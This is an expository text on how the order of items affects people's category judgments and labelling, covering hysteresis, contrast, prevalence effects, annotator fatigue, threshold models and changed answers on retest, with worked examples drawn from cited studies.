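Suppose the person turns back just after switching from "blue" to "green". They have still seen mostly blue squares, so the contrast hasn't changed much, but their last answer was "green", so attachment now pulls them towards green. They will return to "blue" only at *b* − *a* − *h*, which is 2*h* steps below the point where they switched. A reversal therefore measures attachment alone, while complete runs measure the difference between attachment and contrast.

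With *b* = 8, *a* = 1.5 and *h* = 1, for example, a person going up first says "green" at square 8. If they turn back there, they also call squares 7 and 6 green, though they called both blue on the way up, and they don't say "blue" again until square 5. When they come down from square 15, however, they first say "blue" at square 8. The person therefore switches one step early in the complete runs, but keeps saying "green" for two steps after turning back.

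These numbers are invented, and contrast and attachment may not be the right names for the two influences, but there is some evidence for a similar pair outside colour naming. Van Geert's *Hysteresis and adaptation* examined how people judge shapes that gradually change into one another, and looked separately at two effects. In this kind of research, hysteresis pulls a judgment towards what the person just perceived, and adaptation pushes it away from the stimulus they were just shown. *Appendix Chapter 4*, which gives further results from that work, reports that both affected how people categorised a series of shapes that don't depict any identifiable object. When people had to tell shapes apart instead, there was again a hysteresis effect but no evidence of adaptation.

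Anyone reporting an order effect should therefore say whether it came from complete runs or from a reversal. Calling both "hysteresis" obscures that the two effects go in opposite directions for colours.

### Explanations of early switching

Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley explain early switching by what people are trying to do when they choose a word. They base this explanation on a distinction between strict and tolerant uses of a word. A shade is strictly blue if it and every shade that closely resembles it are blue. It is tolerantly blue if it or at least one shade that closely resembles it is blue.

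Suppose that squares 1 to 8 are blue in the ordinary sense, squares 9 to 15 are green, and two squares closely resemble each other if they are no more than two steps apart. Square 6 is strictly blue because all the squares within two steps of it, 4 to 8, are blue. Square 7 is not strictly blue because it closely resembles square 9, which is green. It is both tolerantly blue and tolerantly green. Across the whole series, squares 1 to 6 are strictly blue, squares 7 to 10 are both tolerantly blue and tolerantly green, and squares 11 to 15 are strictly green.

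| Squares | Strictly | Tolerantly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Blue | Blue |
| 7 to 10 | Neither | Both blue and green |
| 11 to 15 | Green | Green |

The borderline cases are squares 7 to 10. There is also a reason to accept "blue and not blue" for them, because each half is true in the tolerant sense. For square 3, "not blue" is false even in that sense, because everything that closely resembles it is blue.

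The explanation then assumes that people want their labels to be both accurate and informative. For squares 1 to 6, the accurate label is "blue". At square 7, neither label is strictly accurate and both are tolerantly accurate, so accuracy favours neither. But "green" is more informative, because it distinguishes the square from the clear blues before it. The person therefore switches to "green" on entering the borderline region. Someone coming from the other end switches to "blue" at square 10 for the same reason.

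This fits the direction of the effect in both naming tasks. It would also explain why the direction of the series made no difference with the samples, since a person matching colours by eye doesn't have to decide how strictly to use a word.

The size of the effect is harder to explain. In the example, people would switch at 6.5 going up and at 10.5 going down, a gap of four steps that spans the whole borderline region. The gaps in the second experiment were only about half a step and one step. Either the borderline region contained little more than one shade, or people switched on entering it only some of the time. The second explanation seems more likely. If it is right, the wish to be informative is at most one tendency competing with others, such as attachment to the last answer.

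Another possible explanation for early switching is that the eyes adapt. After looking at a run of blue squares, people may become less sensitive to blue, so a blue-green square looks greener to them. Raffman argues that the order effects are purely psychological because only the order changed, not the patches or the lighting. That rules out a physical change in what people were looking at, but not a change in their visual system.

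Adaptation could still explain the early switching, even though people didn't match the squares to the green sample any sooner, because they saw the samples with the same adapted eyes. If everything on the screen looked greener, the square and the samples may have shifted together, leaving the match unchanged. A better test would show a neutral grey screen for several seconds before each square, which should reduce the early switching if adaptation causes it.

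People might also switch early because they can tell after a few squares that the blues are getting greener. Someone who expects to say "green" soon may say it too soon. Researchers who measure the limits of the senses have long known this problem as the error of anticipation, and they call the opposite error, repeating an answer for too long, habituation. The matching task provides some evidence against anticipation, because people could predict the next answer just as easily when they matched squares to samples, but they showed no order effect. This isn't conclusive, since the samples may have made each decision easy enough that expectations no longer mattered. With only 19 people, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

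Researchers could test for anticipation by making some runs stop early or turn back without warning, so that people couldn't rely on the direction. They could also start some runs in the middle of the blues. If people switch after a certain number of squares, they should switch further along the series in these runs.

Another possibility is that people judge each square against the ones they have seen recently. After a run of blues, the bluest squares become the standard for "blue", and a blue-green square falls short of it. This resembles adaptation, but it changes the standard rather than how the square looks, so it could affect words such as "expensive" or "rude" that don't describe anything visible. It would also explain the matching result, because the samples provide a standard that doesn't change during the run.

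### Other words and other kinds of series

Most of this evidence comes from colours, and there are good reasons to doubt that other words behave the same way. Hyde and Raffman (2018) acknowledge in *Notes to Sorites Paradox* that the support for Raffman's view comes from experiments on colour words, and that words such as "old" or "rich", which people can't apply just by looking, might give different results.

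The evidence from other materials is mixed. The moving dots showed hysteresis in complete runs, while Van Geert's shapes showed signs of both influences. Colours, dots and shapes are all things people see, so we can infer little from these results about words that people apply based on a description or a number.

Other researchers have studied graded series with different words but without comparing directions. In *Manifestation of Vagueness in Language Use*, Huang (2012) asked 40 native English speakers at Cambridge to pick out, for instance, all the withered leaves from a set that changed in small steps. Participants drew a line somewhere around the borderline region, although they differed about where. If people are reluctant to treat very similar things differently, smaller steps should make them less willing to draw a line. *Tolerance effect in categorisation with vague predicates* (2013)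 describes a similar experiment, with series such as tomatoes that range from red to orange, which also found no sign that small steps make people keep the same label. These results show that people readily draw boundaries in a graded series of everyday objects. But Huang's participants saw the leaves in a random arrangement, so nobody approached the boundary from one particular end.

It would therefore be unwise to assume either hysteresis or negative hysteresis for words about number, size or morality. For example, people might read a series of stories about someone who arrives between one minute and two hours late to meet a friend, and judge whether each delay was rude. Because the number of minutes is easy to remember, someone who set the limit at 20 minutes on the first run could apply the same limit when the order is reversed, and would then appear to have a fixed boundary. A wish to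 appear consistent could instead make people hold on to their last answer, which would produce hysteresis. Comparison with recent stories could produce negative hysteresis, because 25 minutes may seem trivial after several stories about people who were over an hour late.

To find out, an investigator would have to run the series in both directions with the same people, starting half of them from each end and leaving enough time between runs for them to forget their limit. The number of people needed depends on how much the shift varies from person to person. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of two steps, the average for 25 people is accurate to within about 0.8 of a step at 95% confidence, which is barely enough to detect a one-step shift like the larger one in the colour experiment. Getting to within a quarter of a step would take about 250 people.

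The direction matters whenever people label a sorted list only once. Suppose the food agency's panel goes through its produce from the clearest vegetables to the clearest non-vegetables. If they switch early, as people do with colours, they will stop saying "vegetable" too soon and the chapter will cover fewer items. If they start with the non-vegetables and switch early, it will cover more. Hysteresis would reverse both results. Unless someone has tested the word "vegetable" in both directions, the agency can't tell from the finished list whether the order made the category too narrow or too wide, so it can't correct the labels.

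## How earlier items affect labels in an ordinary list

The food agency's panel would probably see a carrot, then a tomato, then a pear. Like most lists, this one doesn't lead people gradually towards a boundary the way a series of squares running from blue to green does. But a label can still depend on the item just before it, the mix of items so far, and how long the person has been working.

### The item just before

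In *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, Stewart, Brown and Chater (2002) used ten tones, each 1% higher in frequency than the one below it. The five lowest tones formed one category and the five highest the other. Ten students heard the tones in a seemingly random order, said which category each belonged to, and then saw the correct answer. The researchers made the two middle tones, 5 and 6, follow tone 1 or tone 10 unusually often.

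People correctly classified tone 5 as low more often after tone 10, which is in the high category, than after tone 1, which is also in the low category. After a very low tone, they were more likely to call a fairly low one high. This shift away from the previous item is called contrast, and a shift towards it is called assimilation.

On the other tones, people repeated their last answer slightly more often than the correct answer repeated, which is evidence against the explanation that they simply preferred to switch between the two answers. In a second experiment, with semicircles of different sizes, the effect was about half as large. Stewart and colleagues suggest that shapes are easier than tones to judge on their own, perhaps because people can compare them with the edges of the screen.

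People who can't hold a boundary in memory may fall back on comparing each item with the one before. They would keep the previous category when the new tone is close to the last one and switch when it is far away. Stewart and colleagues calculated that someone using this strategy could get 85% of the tones right without knowing where the boundary is. Many of the mistakes would come after a large jump within one category, such as from tone 1 to tone 5. The observed effects were smaller than this strategy predicts, so people probably don't rely on it entirely.

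When people have to say which of the ten tones they heard, they tend to err towards the previous tone instead. After tone 1, for example, they may call tone 6 "5". Stewart had the same people do both tasks in alternate blocks, and they showed this assimilation when they identified tones and contrast when they sorted them into two categories. Stewart and colleagues could not explain the difference.

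Labellers are seldom shown the correct answer after each item, but they know what they answered last time. Hampton (2017), in *Perceptual contrast and response assimilation in sequential categorization without feedback*, separated the effect of the last answer from that of the last item. Nineteen students saw seven images ranging from a kitten to a puppy, in a mixed order, and called each a cat or a dog. They sometimes gave different answers to the same middle image, so Hampton could vary either the previous image or the previous answer while holding the other constant.

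People tended to repeat their last answer when the previous image was held constant, but their judgments shifted away from the previous image when the previous answer was held constant. For example, after answering "dog", they called a borderline image a cat about 20% of the time if the previous image had been one step more cat-like, but over 50% of the time if it had been three steps more dog-like. In a second experiment, 23 students judged blends of two celebrities, Eva Longoria and Victoria Beckham. They said "Eva" 61% of the time if that had been their last answer, and 40% if it hadn't.

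These may be the same two effects that seem to compete in colour series, contrast and a tendency to repeat the last answer. They usually compete in an ordinary list too. A clear dog tends to get the answer "dog", so contrast pushes the next answer towards "cat" while the tendency to repeat pushes it towards "dog". Hampton gives another possible reason for the repeated answers, which is that a person's threshold may drift during the session. They would then say "cat" more often for a while and "dog" more often later, even if no answer influenced the next.

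Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, analysed text labels from paid online workers and found that giving an answer could make a worker either more or less likely to give it again on the next item. Workers were less likely to repeat an answer when judging whether one sentence followed from another and when saying which of two events happened first, even after the researchers controlled for the correct answer. Among the more accurate workers, someone with a 50% chance of answering "true" after a "false" would have had about a 46% chance after a "true" in the first task and 36% in the second.

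When workers rated translations on a 100-point scale, they gave slightly higher scores after giving the previous translation a high score. This effect was small among reliable workers and several times larger among workers whose ratings failed the quality checks. Among reliable workers, it weakened over a batch of 100 translations, perhaps because they were still getting used to the scale at the start.

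The type of question alone is not a safe guide to whether earlier items will produce contrast or assimilation. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one person scoring texts on a scale noticed that they gave lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts. This is only one person's impression, but it is a possible counterexample to the idea that two-way choices produce contrast and fine scales produce assimilation.

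### When clear members become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots that ranged from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. For some students, half the dots always came from the blue half of the range. For the others, that share fell in steps after the first 200 dots, to 6% for the last 650. As blue dots became rarer, the second group began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the group that saw a constant mix did not.

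Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change, and they tested it in six further studies.

| What people judged | People analysed | What the researchers changed | The category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue dots | 39 | Warned people that blue dots would become rarer | Widened |
| Blue dots | 91 | Asked some people to be consistent, and offered some of those a bonus | Widened |
| Blue dots | 37 | Cut the share of blue dots suddenly for some people | Widened |
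| Blue dots | 22 | Raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50% | Narrowed |
| Threatening faces | 48 | Cut the share of threatening faces from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| Unethical research proposals | 84 | Cut the share of unethical proposals from 33% to 4% | Widened |

The bonus was small, $10 for each of the five most consistent students, but it may have helped. In the researchers' model, the coefficient for the effect was about 22 for students with no special instruction, 28 for those only asked to be consistent, and 15 for those also offered the chance of a bonus. There is no sign that simply asking people to be consistent reduced the effect. The coefficient is only a rough guide to the size of the shift, because it also reflects how sharply people distinguished the colours.

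The study of research proposals comes closest to labelling against a written policy. Students approved or rejected 240 short proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieved itching. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

None of these students were told whether their answers were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, had people judge dots with and without feedback, and analysed the answers of 51 of them. After 200 of the 600 dots, the share from the blue half fell from 50% to 10%. People then called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they got no feedback, as the students had, but fewer when they got feedback.

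Lyu and colleagues suggest that without feedback, people notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while with feedback, they see that more of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious. The researchers found a similar pattern with rounded and bumpy shapes, except that people who had the feedback session first showed no widening in the session without feedback.

The widening was also weak in a larger study of medical images. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) used data from 803 people on an image-labelling app, who judged whether pictures showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. With feedback, people were more reluctant to say "melanoma" when 20% of the images showed one than when 50% did. Without feedback, they were slightly less reluctant at 20%, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. But the share of melanomas stayed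 the same within each block of 80 images, so the study did not test what happens as melanomas become rarer.

After a block with few melanomas and full feedback, people remained more reluctant to report one in the next block, and a longer break between the two made no significant difference. If violations are rare in a labelling job, telling labellers when they get a test item wrong could therefore make them miss borderline violations and keep missing them in the next batch. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes a breast-screening experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which feedback that exaggerated missed cancers instead made people too ready to report cancer.

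The name "concept change" may be too strong. According to range-frequency theory, people judge an item partly by its position between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among all the items they have seen. If the dots are numbered from 1, the purplest, to 100, the bluest, and all are equally common, dot 45 is bluer than 44% of the dots shown. If 94% of the dots shown come from the purple half, it is bluer than about 83% of them. Its position between the extremes is still about 44%, so someone who gives position and rank equal weight would move it from 44% to about 64% of the way to "very blue".

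The theory predicts that adding even bluer dots would counteract the shift, because dot 45 would then be further from the blue extreme. Albrecht and Spektor report in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that Levari tested this in 2022 and that widening the range on the rare side reduced or eliminated the effect. They also cite experiments in which people's category widened when they judged women's body size but not men's. A theory based only on the mix of items can't easily explain that difference.

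Contrast with the last item could also produce at least part of the widening. Suppose people call a middle dot blue 60% of the time after a purple dot and 40% of the time after a blue one. With an even mix of purple and blue dots, they call it blue 50% of the time. When 94% of the dots are purple, the middle dot nearly always follows a purple one, so the figure rises to about 59% even though people judge the same way as before. One could test this by comparing early and late answers using only dots that follow a purple dot. If the difference disappears, contrast with the last item is enough to explain the effect.

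The mix of items may also affect more than which label people choose. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports that the mix changed how similar colours seemed to people, even when they didn't have to name them.

### Position in the session and recent decisions

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed 44,550 annotations of 3,000 tweets by 908 people in the United States. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The last tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive.

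Beck and colleagues suggest that tired or bored annotators may use these labels less often. But everyone who labelled a given tweet saw it at the same position, so the later tweets may just have been slightly milder, as the researchers acknowledge. The shared order also makes their results less certain than they appear, because their standard errors are about what one would get by treating every label as independent, even though each tweet has around 15 labels. If the true share of "hate speech" labels varies between tweets with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error for the decline in that label should be about twice as large, which would put the decline less than two standard errors from zero.

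Tired labellers may also start repeating the same label. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators' runs of identical labels averaged 1.4 to 1.5 items at first and 1.7 to 1.9 by the last batches, and agreement fell. Longer runs are a useful warning sign, but a change in the mix of items can also cause them. Three equally common labels in random order give runs averaging 1.5 items, while a split of 60%, 20% and 20% gives about 1.8.

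People who make decisions for a living may instead avoid repeating their previous decision. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied refugee asylum rulings, loan application reviews and baseball umpires' calls. In all three, people who had decided one case one way were more likely to decide the next the other way, for reasons unrelated to the merits of the cases.

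The researchers' preferred explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes is less likely than it really is. A presentation by Chen and colleagues compares a real series of 21 coin flips with one that people might imagine. The imagined series changes between heads and tails 14 times and never has more than two of the same in a row. The real one changes 10 times and includes a run of five heads and a run of five tails. A judge who thinks about chance in a similar way may doubt a third consecutive grant of asylum even if all three applicants deserve it.

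The effect was stronger after longer streaks, among less experienced people, when cases came close together, and when people had weaker incentives to be accurate. Much of this also applies to labellers who work quickly through hundreds of items for a flat fee. Chen and colleagues found that quotas, learning and a wish to treat all parties fairly fit the evidence less well, but they could not completely rule out contrast. A judge who has just granted asylum has probably just heard a strong case, which may make the next one look weaker.

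Hampton's method could help test whether the gambler's fallacy is responsible. If it is, judges should tend to reverse their last decision even when the previous cases were equally strong. The students who judged cats and dogs tended to repeat their last answer, but they may not have expected a particular balance of answers, whereas a judge might.

### Finding order effects in a labelling log

A log should record, for each label, who gave it, when, at what position, and which item and label came just before. With that, an investigator can extend the regression that Mathur and colleagues used:

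log-odds of "yes" = *a* + *b*₁ × last label + *b*₂ × last item + *b*₃ × recent mix + *b*₄ × position + controls.

The last label is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The last item's value is the share of other people who say "yes" to it, and the recent mix is the share of clear members among, for example, the previous 50 items. The controls are the share of other people who say "yes" to the current item and the labeller's usual share of "yes" labels.

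| Result | Likely meaning | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| *b*₁ above zero | Attachment to the last answer | A drifting threshold |
| *b*₁ below zero | Avoiding repeats | Counting the current label in the labeller's usual share |
| *b*₂ below zero | Contrast with the last item | An order that tends to alternate similar items |
| *b*₃ below zero | Widening when clear members are rare | Fatigue, if the mix changes steadily over the session |
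| *b*₄ other than zero | Fatigue, practice or drift | Different kinds of items early and late |

Without the previous item's value, *b*₁ would mix attachment to the previous answer with contrast to the previous item, and the two could cancel out. The results from Mathur and colleagues have this limitation because they controlled for the correct answer to the current item but not to the previous one. To tell attachment from a drifting threshold, it helps to compare how well the last label and the label ten items back predict the current one. Attachment to a single answer should fade quickly, whereas a slow drift would link the current label to both.

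When calculating a labeller's usual share of "yes" answers, researchers have to leave out the label under study, as Mathur and colleagues did. Suppose someone says "yes" to five items out of ten. For any one of those five, only four of the other nine labels are "yes". That is 44%, compared with 50% for the whole list, so the person would seem to avoid repeats even if the answers were in random order.

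These effects are hard to measure with a small log. If an item gets "yes" about half the time and half of its labels follow a "yes", it takes about 1,000 labels to measure the difference in "yes" rate between the two halves to within six percentage points. As in a retest, pooling borderline items and leaving out clear ones helps.

A more direct way to detect drift is to give all labellers the same borderline items, placed early for half of them and late for the rest. To test for widening, researchers can keep the items' position fixed and vary the number of clear members around them. Hidden repeats allow comparisons within the same person, but many are needed. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled phrases in research papers, with 80 hidden repeats each. One changed a label to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which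 gives no sign of drift. The other changed a label to "annoying" twice and never away from it, but two changes are too few to detect drift, even when both go in the same direction.

For papers from 2026, 5.6% of the second annotator's labels were "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which the annotator labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. A straight line fitted to the whole log would have suggested a gradual change, so it's worth plotting the rate by position and by day before fitting a line.

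Giving each labeller a separate random order, which a retest needs anyway, also keeps order effects from distorting an item's share of "yes" answers. Suppose a borderline item gets 60% "yes" after a clear nonmember and 40% after a clear member. If everyone sees it after the same nonmember, its share will be close to 60% however many people label it. If each labeller has a separate random order and the item follows members and nonmembers equally often, its share will be close to 50%. Mathur and colleagues found this problem in translation ratings collected in a shared order. Translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one in a single worker's ratings, and still 0.12 higher in the average of 15 workers' ratings.

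Separate orders don't make individual labels any steadier. If 20% of people say "yes" only after a nonmember and everyone else has a firm answer, a retest in a new random order gives a change rate of 10%, because half of that 20% will see the other kind of item beforehand. The order effect no longer shifts the average, but it adds to the disagreement between labels. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* suggests that different orders may explain part of the disagreement between its annotators.

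Randomizing the order also doesn't remove changes that affect the whole list. If everyone becomes less willing to say "hateful" as they tire, each item still gets its share of early and late labels, so comparisons between items remain fair, but the overall rate of "hateful" labels is too low. Shuffling also can't correct for an unusual mix of items. If only 2% of the items are clear violations, they will be rare in almost every stretch of every order, and all the labellers will judge the borderline items in comparison with a list that has few clear violations.

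## Why an answer changes, and whether the change is an error

Seeing several clear examples of fruit may change someone's answer about an olive, but it won't make them call a hammer a fruit. Small influences change only answers that were already close to changing. To explain why answers change, we need to know what brings an answer that close and whether anything can reverse a firm one.

### The threshold model

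In the threshold model, which Hampton set out in 2007, a person compares how well an item fits a category with how much fit they require, and says "yes" if the item seems to pass. Neither side of the comparison is perfectly steady. Someone may picture heavy brass bookends one day and cheap plastic ones the next, or may just be stricter about furniture that day. The chance of a "yes" therefore rises along an S-shaped curve:

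chance of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*f* − *t*))).

Here *f* is the item's fit, *t* is the person's usual threshold, and *s* sets how steep the curve is. In *A probabilistic threshold model*, Verheyen, Hampton and Storms (2010) analysed category judgments with the Rasch model, a version in which the curve is equally steep for every item. If *s* is 1 and the two answers are independent, the change rates are as follows.

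| Fit minus threshold | Chance of "yes" | Change rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% |

Items equally far above and below the threshold have the same change rate. An item two units below it gets a "yes" 12% of the time and has a change rate of 21%, as does an item two units above. If a list's items were spread evenly from five units below a person's threshold to five units above, the 40% of items within two units of the threshold would produce 77% of the changed answers.

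The model also explains why people disagree with each other more often than with themselves. If an item's fit is one unit above Anna's threshold and one unit below Ben's, each of them would change their answer 39% of the time when asked again, but they would disagree with each other 61% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between fit and threshold, so yes and no labels can't show whether the fit or the threshold moved.

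Hampton tested the basic idea on the 1978 data, using the typicality ratings to measure fit. After an adjustment for lists that contained more members than others, the best curve gives a 50% chance of "yes" at a typicality of about 5.1, with 26% at 4, 70% at 6 and 86% at 7. The predicted and actual shares of "yes" had a correlation of 0.93. Easy items, such as whether a car is an animal, raise that figure, but the correlation was still 0.85 for the 324 items on which the students were not nearly unanimous.

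This is good evidence that typicality and membership are closely related, but weaker evidence about changed answers, because a curve fitted to everyone's pooled answers can't distinguish people who change their answers from people who consistently disagree with each other. The link to changed answers comes from McCloskey and Glucksberg's finding that people changed their answers most often on the items that divided the group.

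The fit also varied by category. Among the borderline items, the correlation between typicality and a rescaled share of "yes" answers was 0.98 for birds but only 0.68 for fish and for animals. Across all categories, 36 of the 482 items fell far from the curve. People accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit more often than the items' typicality would predict, and orange juice less often. They were also surprisingly reluctant to call a refrigerator furniture.

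To find out why, Hampton asked 20 students in Chicago about the same items. People gave unfamiliar things low typicality ratings but were willing to accept them as members. Parts and products, such as orange juice, seemed typical because of their association with the category. Technical facts had more influence on membership decisions than on typicality ratings. For man-made things, people were less likely to accept an item as a member if it fit another category better, as a refrigerator may fit better with appliances. Typicality and the other factors that mattered across all categories together accounted for 81% of the variation among the borderline items.

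Some students called sharks, stingrays and seahorses fish "only technically speaking", while others said that technically they were not fish. Hampton suggests that these students may have believed the category had a more technical basis without knowing enough to apply it. A person who uses the everyday idea of a fish on one occasion and tries to use the technical one on the next could change their answer without changing how closely they require an animal to fit the idea.

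### A change of criterion

Suppose people have scored six activities from 0 to 10 for competition and for physical effort. Someone calls an activity a sport if it scores at least 5 on the quality they care about. These scores are invented.

| Activity | Competition | Effort | Sport, by competition | Sport, by effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 9 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Chess | 9 | 1 | Yes | No |
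| Darts | 7 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Hiking | 1 | 7 | No | Yes |
| Aerobics | 2 | 8 | No | Yes |
| Sunbathing | 0 | 0 | No | No |

If this person judges by competition and raises the threshold from 5 to 8, only the answer for darts changes. If they keep the threshold at 5 but judge by effort, four of the six answers change, including the one for chess, which was far from the threshold on both criteria.

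Researchers had usually attributed people's changed answers to shifting thresholds and assumed that criteria differed only between people. Verheyen and colleagues tested that assumption with their Leuven retest. They used a mixture model, which assumes that the answers come from groups of people not labelled in advance. Each group has its own scores for how well the items fit the category, and each person in a group has their own threshold. The model is used to estimate the groups from the answers and then the group each person most probably belongs to.

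The last step compares odds. Suppose 80% of the competition group and 40% of the effort group call chess a sport, while 40% of the competition group and 80% of the effort group call hiking one. A "yes" to chess is twice as likely from the competition group, and a "no" to hiking is three times as likely. Together, the two answers favour the competition group by 6 to 1. If the same person says "no" to chess and "yes" to hiking a month later, the new answers favour the effort group by 6 to 1.

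To estimate the groups reliably, the researchers added answers that about 250 other people had given to each category in earlier studies. They entered each student's two sessions as if they came from different people. The program placed 73% of the students in different groups in the two sessions for at least one of the six categories. (By coincidence, 73% is also the share who changed at least one answer in every category.) About 32% changed groups for two categories and 3% for three.

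The headline figure is high partly because each student had six chances to move, one in each category. Students moved in about 19% of student-category pairs, ranging from 12% for ways of getting to London to 28% for tools. If every student had an independent 19% chance of moving in each category, about 71% would move at least once.

Verheyen and colleagues also warn that their figures probably overstate how common such changes are, because they chose categories with known differences in criteria. Even in these categories, a change of criterion can't explain most of the inconsistency. For example, all 60 students changed at least one answer about tools, but 43 stayed in the same group.

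Some students may also have been moved to a different group without changing their criterion. A person who always goes by competition but wavers a little could, by chance, give answers that look more like the effort group's. However, the students who moved tended to have a high probability of belonging to one group in the first session and a low probability of belonging to it in the second. Someone whose answers fell between groups would more often get middling probabilities. A stricter check would be to simulate people who never change their criterion but waver by a realistic amount, and count how many the program still moves.

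People also differ from one another in how they assess items and in the threshold they set for category membership. Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms (2019), in *Age-related degree and criteria differences in semantic categorization*, found both differences between older and younger people in the answers of 1,868 adults, with older people setting lower thresholds. Age can't explain why the same student gives two different answers a month apart. Verheyen and colleagues suggest that people know several meanings of an ordinary category word, such as "fish" in zoology and "fish" on a menu, and that a different one may come to mind each time. For a category such as "ways of getting to London", the goals of comfort and speed may compete, and the answer may depend on which one the person has in mind.

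### A fresh sample of considerations

Koriat and Sorka take this idea further. In their account, people have no stored answer for many items, so they think of a few relevant points and give the answer that most of them favour. When the researchers asked people whether an egg is an animal, the points in favour included that eggs contain DNA and that strict vegans won't eat them, while the points against included that eggs can't breathe. The same person may think of different points a week later and so give a different answer.

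To derive predictions, Koriat and Sorka simulated people who draw up to seven points at random from a shared pool, stop early if three in a row agree, and go with the majority. If 70% of the points favour "yes", the simulated people say "yes" about 87% of the time. In a retest, about 23% would change their answer, even though the pool, the person and the question are the same.

The simulation also predicts that people who give the less common answer to an item should be less sure and slower than people who give the common answer. A "no" drawn from a pool that mostly favours "yes" will usually rest on a narrow majority. In a full sample of seven from the 70% pool, the chance that at least six points favour "yes" is 33%, but the chance that at least six favour "no" is only 0.4%.

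The results fit this account. In the first round, students who gave the majority answer to a disputed item had an average confidence of 85 out of 100 and took 4.3 seconds. Those who gave the minority answer averaged 75 and took 5.2 seconds. The same was true within each person. When students changed their answers over the seven rounds, their less frequent answer had an average confidence of 63, compared with 74 for their more frequent one, and took about half a second longer.

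Koriat and Sorka think it is unclear how some rival models would explain a difference in confidence between two answers to the same item. The threshold model can explain it if people feel surer when an item seems further from their threshold. Suppose an item's apparent fit varies along a bell curve and is on average one standard deviation above the threshold. When the person says "yes", the item seems on average 1.29 standard deviations from the threshold, and when they say "no", it seems 0.53 away. For a clearer item, two standard deviations above, the figures are 2.06 and 0.37. The gap grows as the item gets clearer, and Koriat and Sorka found the same pattern in confidence. Their results are therefore good evidence that chance variation enters into each judgment, but they don't show that people reach their answers by sampling separate considerations.

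Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence that the points matter. In it, 36 students read a short passage before each of ten questions. Some passages brought the usual answer to mind and others favoured the opposite one. Students gave the less usual answer 42% of the time after passages favouring the usual answer and 64% of the time after passages favouring the opposite. When the same student answered after both kinds of passage, 36% of the answers changed in the expected direction and 4% in the other. For three questions, including whether fishing is a sport, the majority answer reversed. The experiment shows that different considerations can change an answer, but not how often they come to mind without a prompt.

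Koriat and Sorka point out a difficulty with their own account. It is easy to list reasons why coconut is a fruit, but people who say that chicken isn't one may just be finding no reason to say "yes", rather than drawing on a pool of reasons for "no".

### Telling the causes apart

A tester who knows only how many answers changed can't identify the cause. The pattern of changes across a category gives more away.

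| Cause | Items that change | Direction of one person's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wavering item by item | Those near the threshold | Both ways, with no pattern |
| A stricter or looser threshold for a whole session | Those near the threshold | Mostly one way |
| A different criterion | Those on which the criteria disagree | One kind of item gained, another lost |
| Learning what an item is | Unfamiliar ones | Towards the answer that informed people give |

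To use this table for "sport", the tester needs several activities like chess, several like hiking, and independent ratings of each for competition and effort. Suppose a person changes eight answers. If they are wavering item by item, each change is as likely to be from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes", however typical the item is. All eight would go the same way with a probability of 2 in 256, or 0.8%, so that result would suggest a shift in the threshold. If four competitive activities change to "no" and four strenuous ones change to "yes", the changes fit a switch of criterion from competition to effort. Wavering would produce that pattern or its exact reverse with the same 0.8% probability.

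Such patterns mean little when each person changes only two or three answers. In that case, the tester can fit a mixture model to many people's answers at once, as Verheyen and colleagues did.

Confidence ratings can also help explain why an answer changed. People who waver because a case is near their threshold should be unsure of their answers. Someone who is 95% sure in March that chess is a sport and 95% sure in April that it isn't has more likely changed their criterion, learned something or misread the question. Researchers can also ask people for their reasons, but only after the last label, because giving a reason in the first round may fix one criterion in their minds. Even then, people may invent a reason to fit their answer.

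The layout of the task affects whether a tester can tell a change of criterion from wavering over single items. The Leuven students judged one category at a time, so they could carry a criterion over from one item to the next. The Haifa students saw ten categories mixed together. If a person picks a new criterion each time "sport" comes up, the changes in their yes and no labels will look like item-by-item wavering.

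### If the word has a hidden boundary

Suppose someone says that a 180 cm man is tall in March and that he is not tall in April, with the same information both times. Whether they made a mistake depends on what makes it true that a man is tall.

Epistemicists hold that "tall" has a sharp boundary and that nobody can find out where it is. Their best argument is that if taking away a millimetre could never turn a tall man into one who isn't tall, a man one metre in height would be tall, so at some point a millimetre must make the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Williamson argues that we can't locate that point because it depends on how a great many speakers use the word, in ways as hard to predict as the weather months ahead. On his account, someone who correctly believed that a man just above the boundary was tall would be right by luck, and so wouldn't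 know it.

On this view, if the boundary did not move, anyone who changed their answer was wrong exactly once. The share of wrong labels must then be at least half the change rate. The 1978 students changed 12% of their answers, so at least 6% of their labels would be wrong. The share could be much higher, because people can also give the same wrong answer twice.

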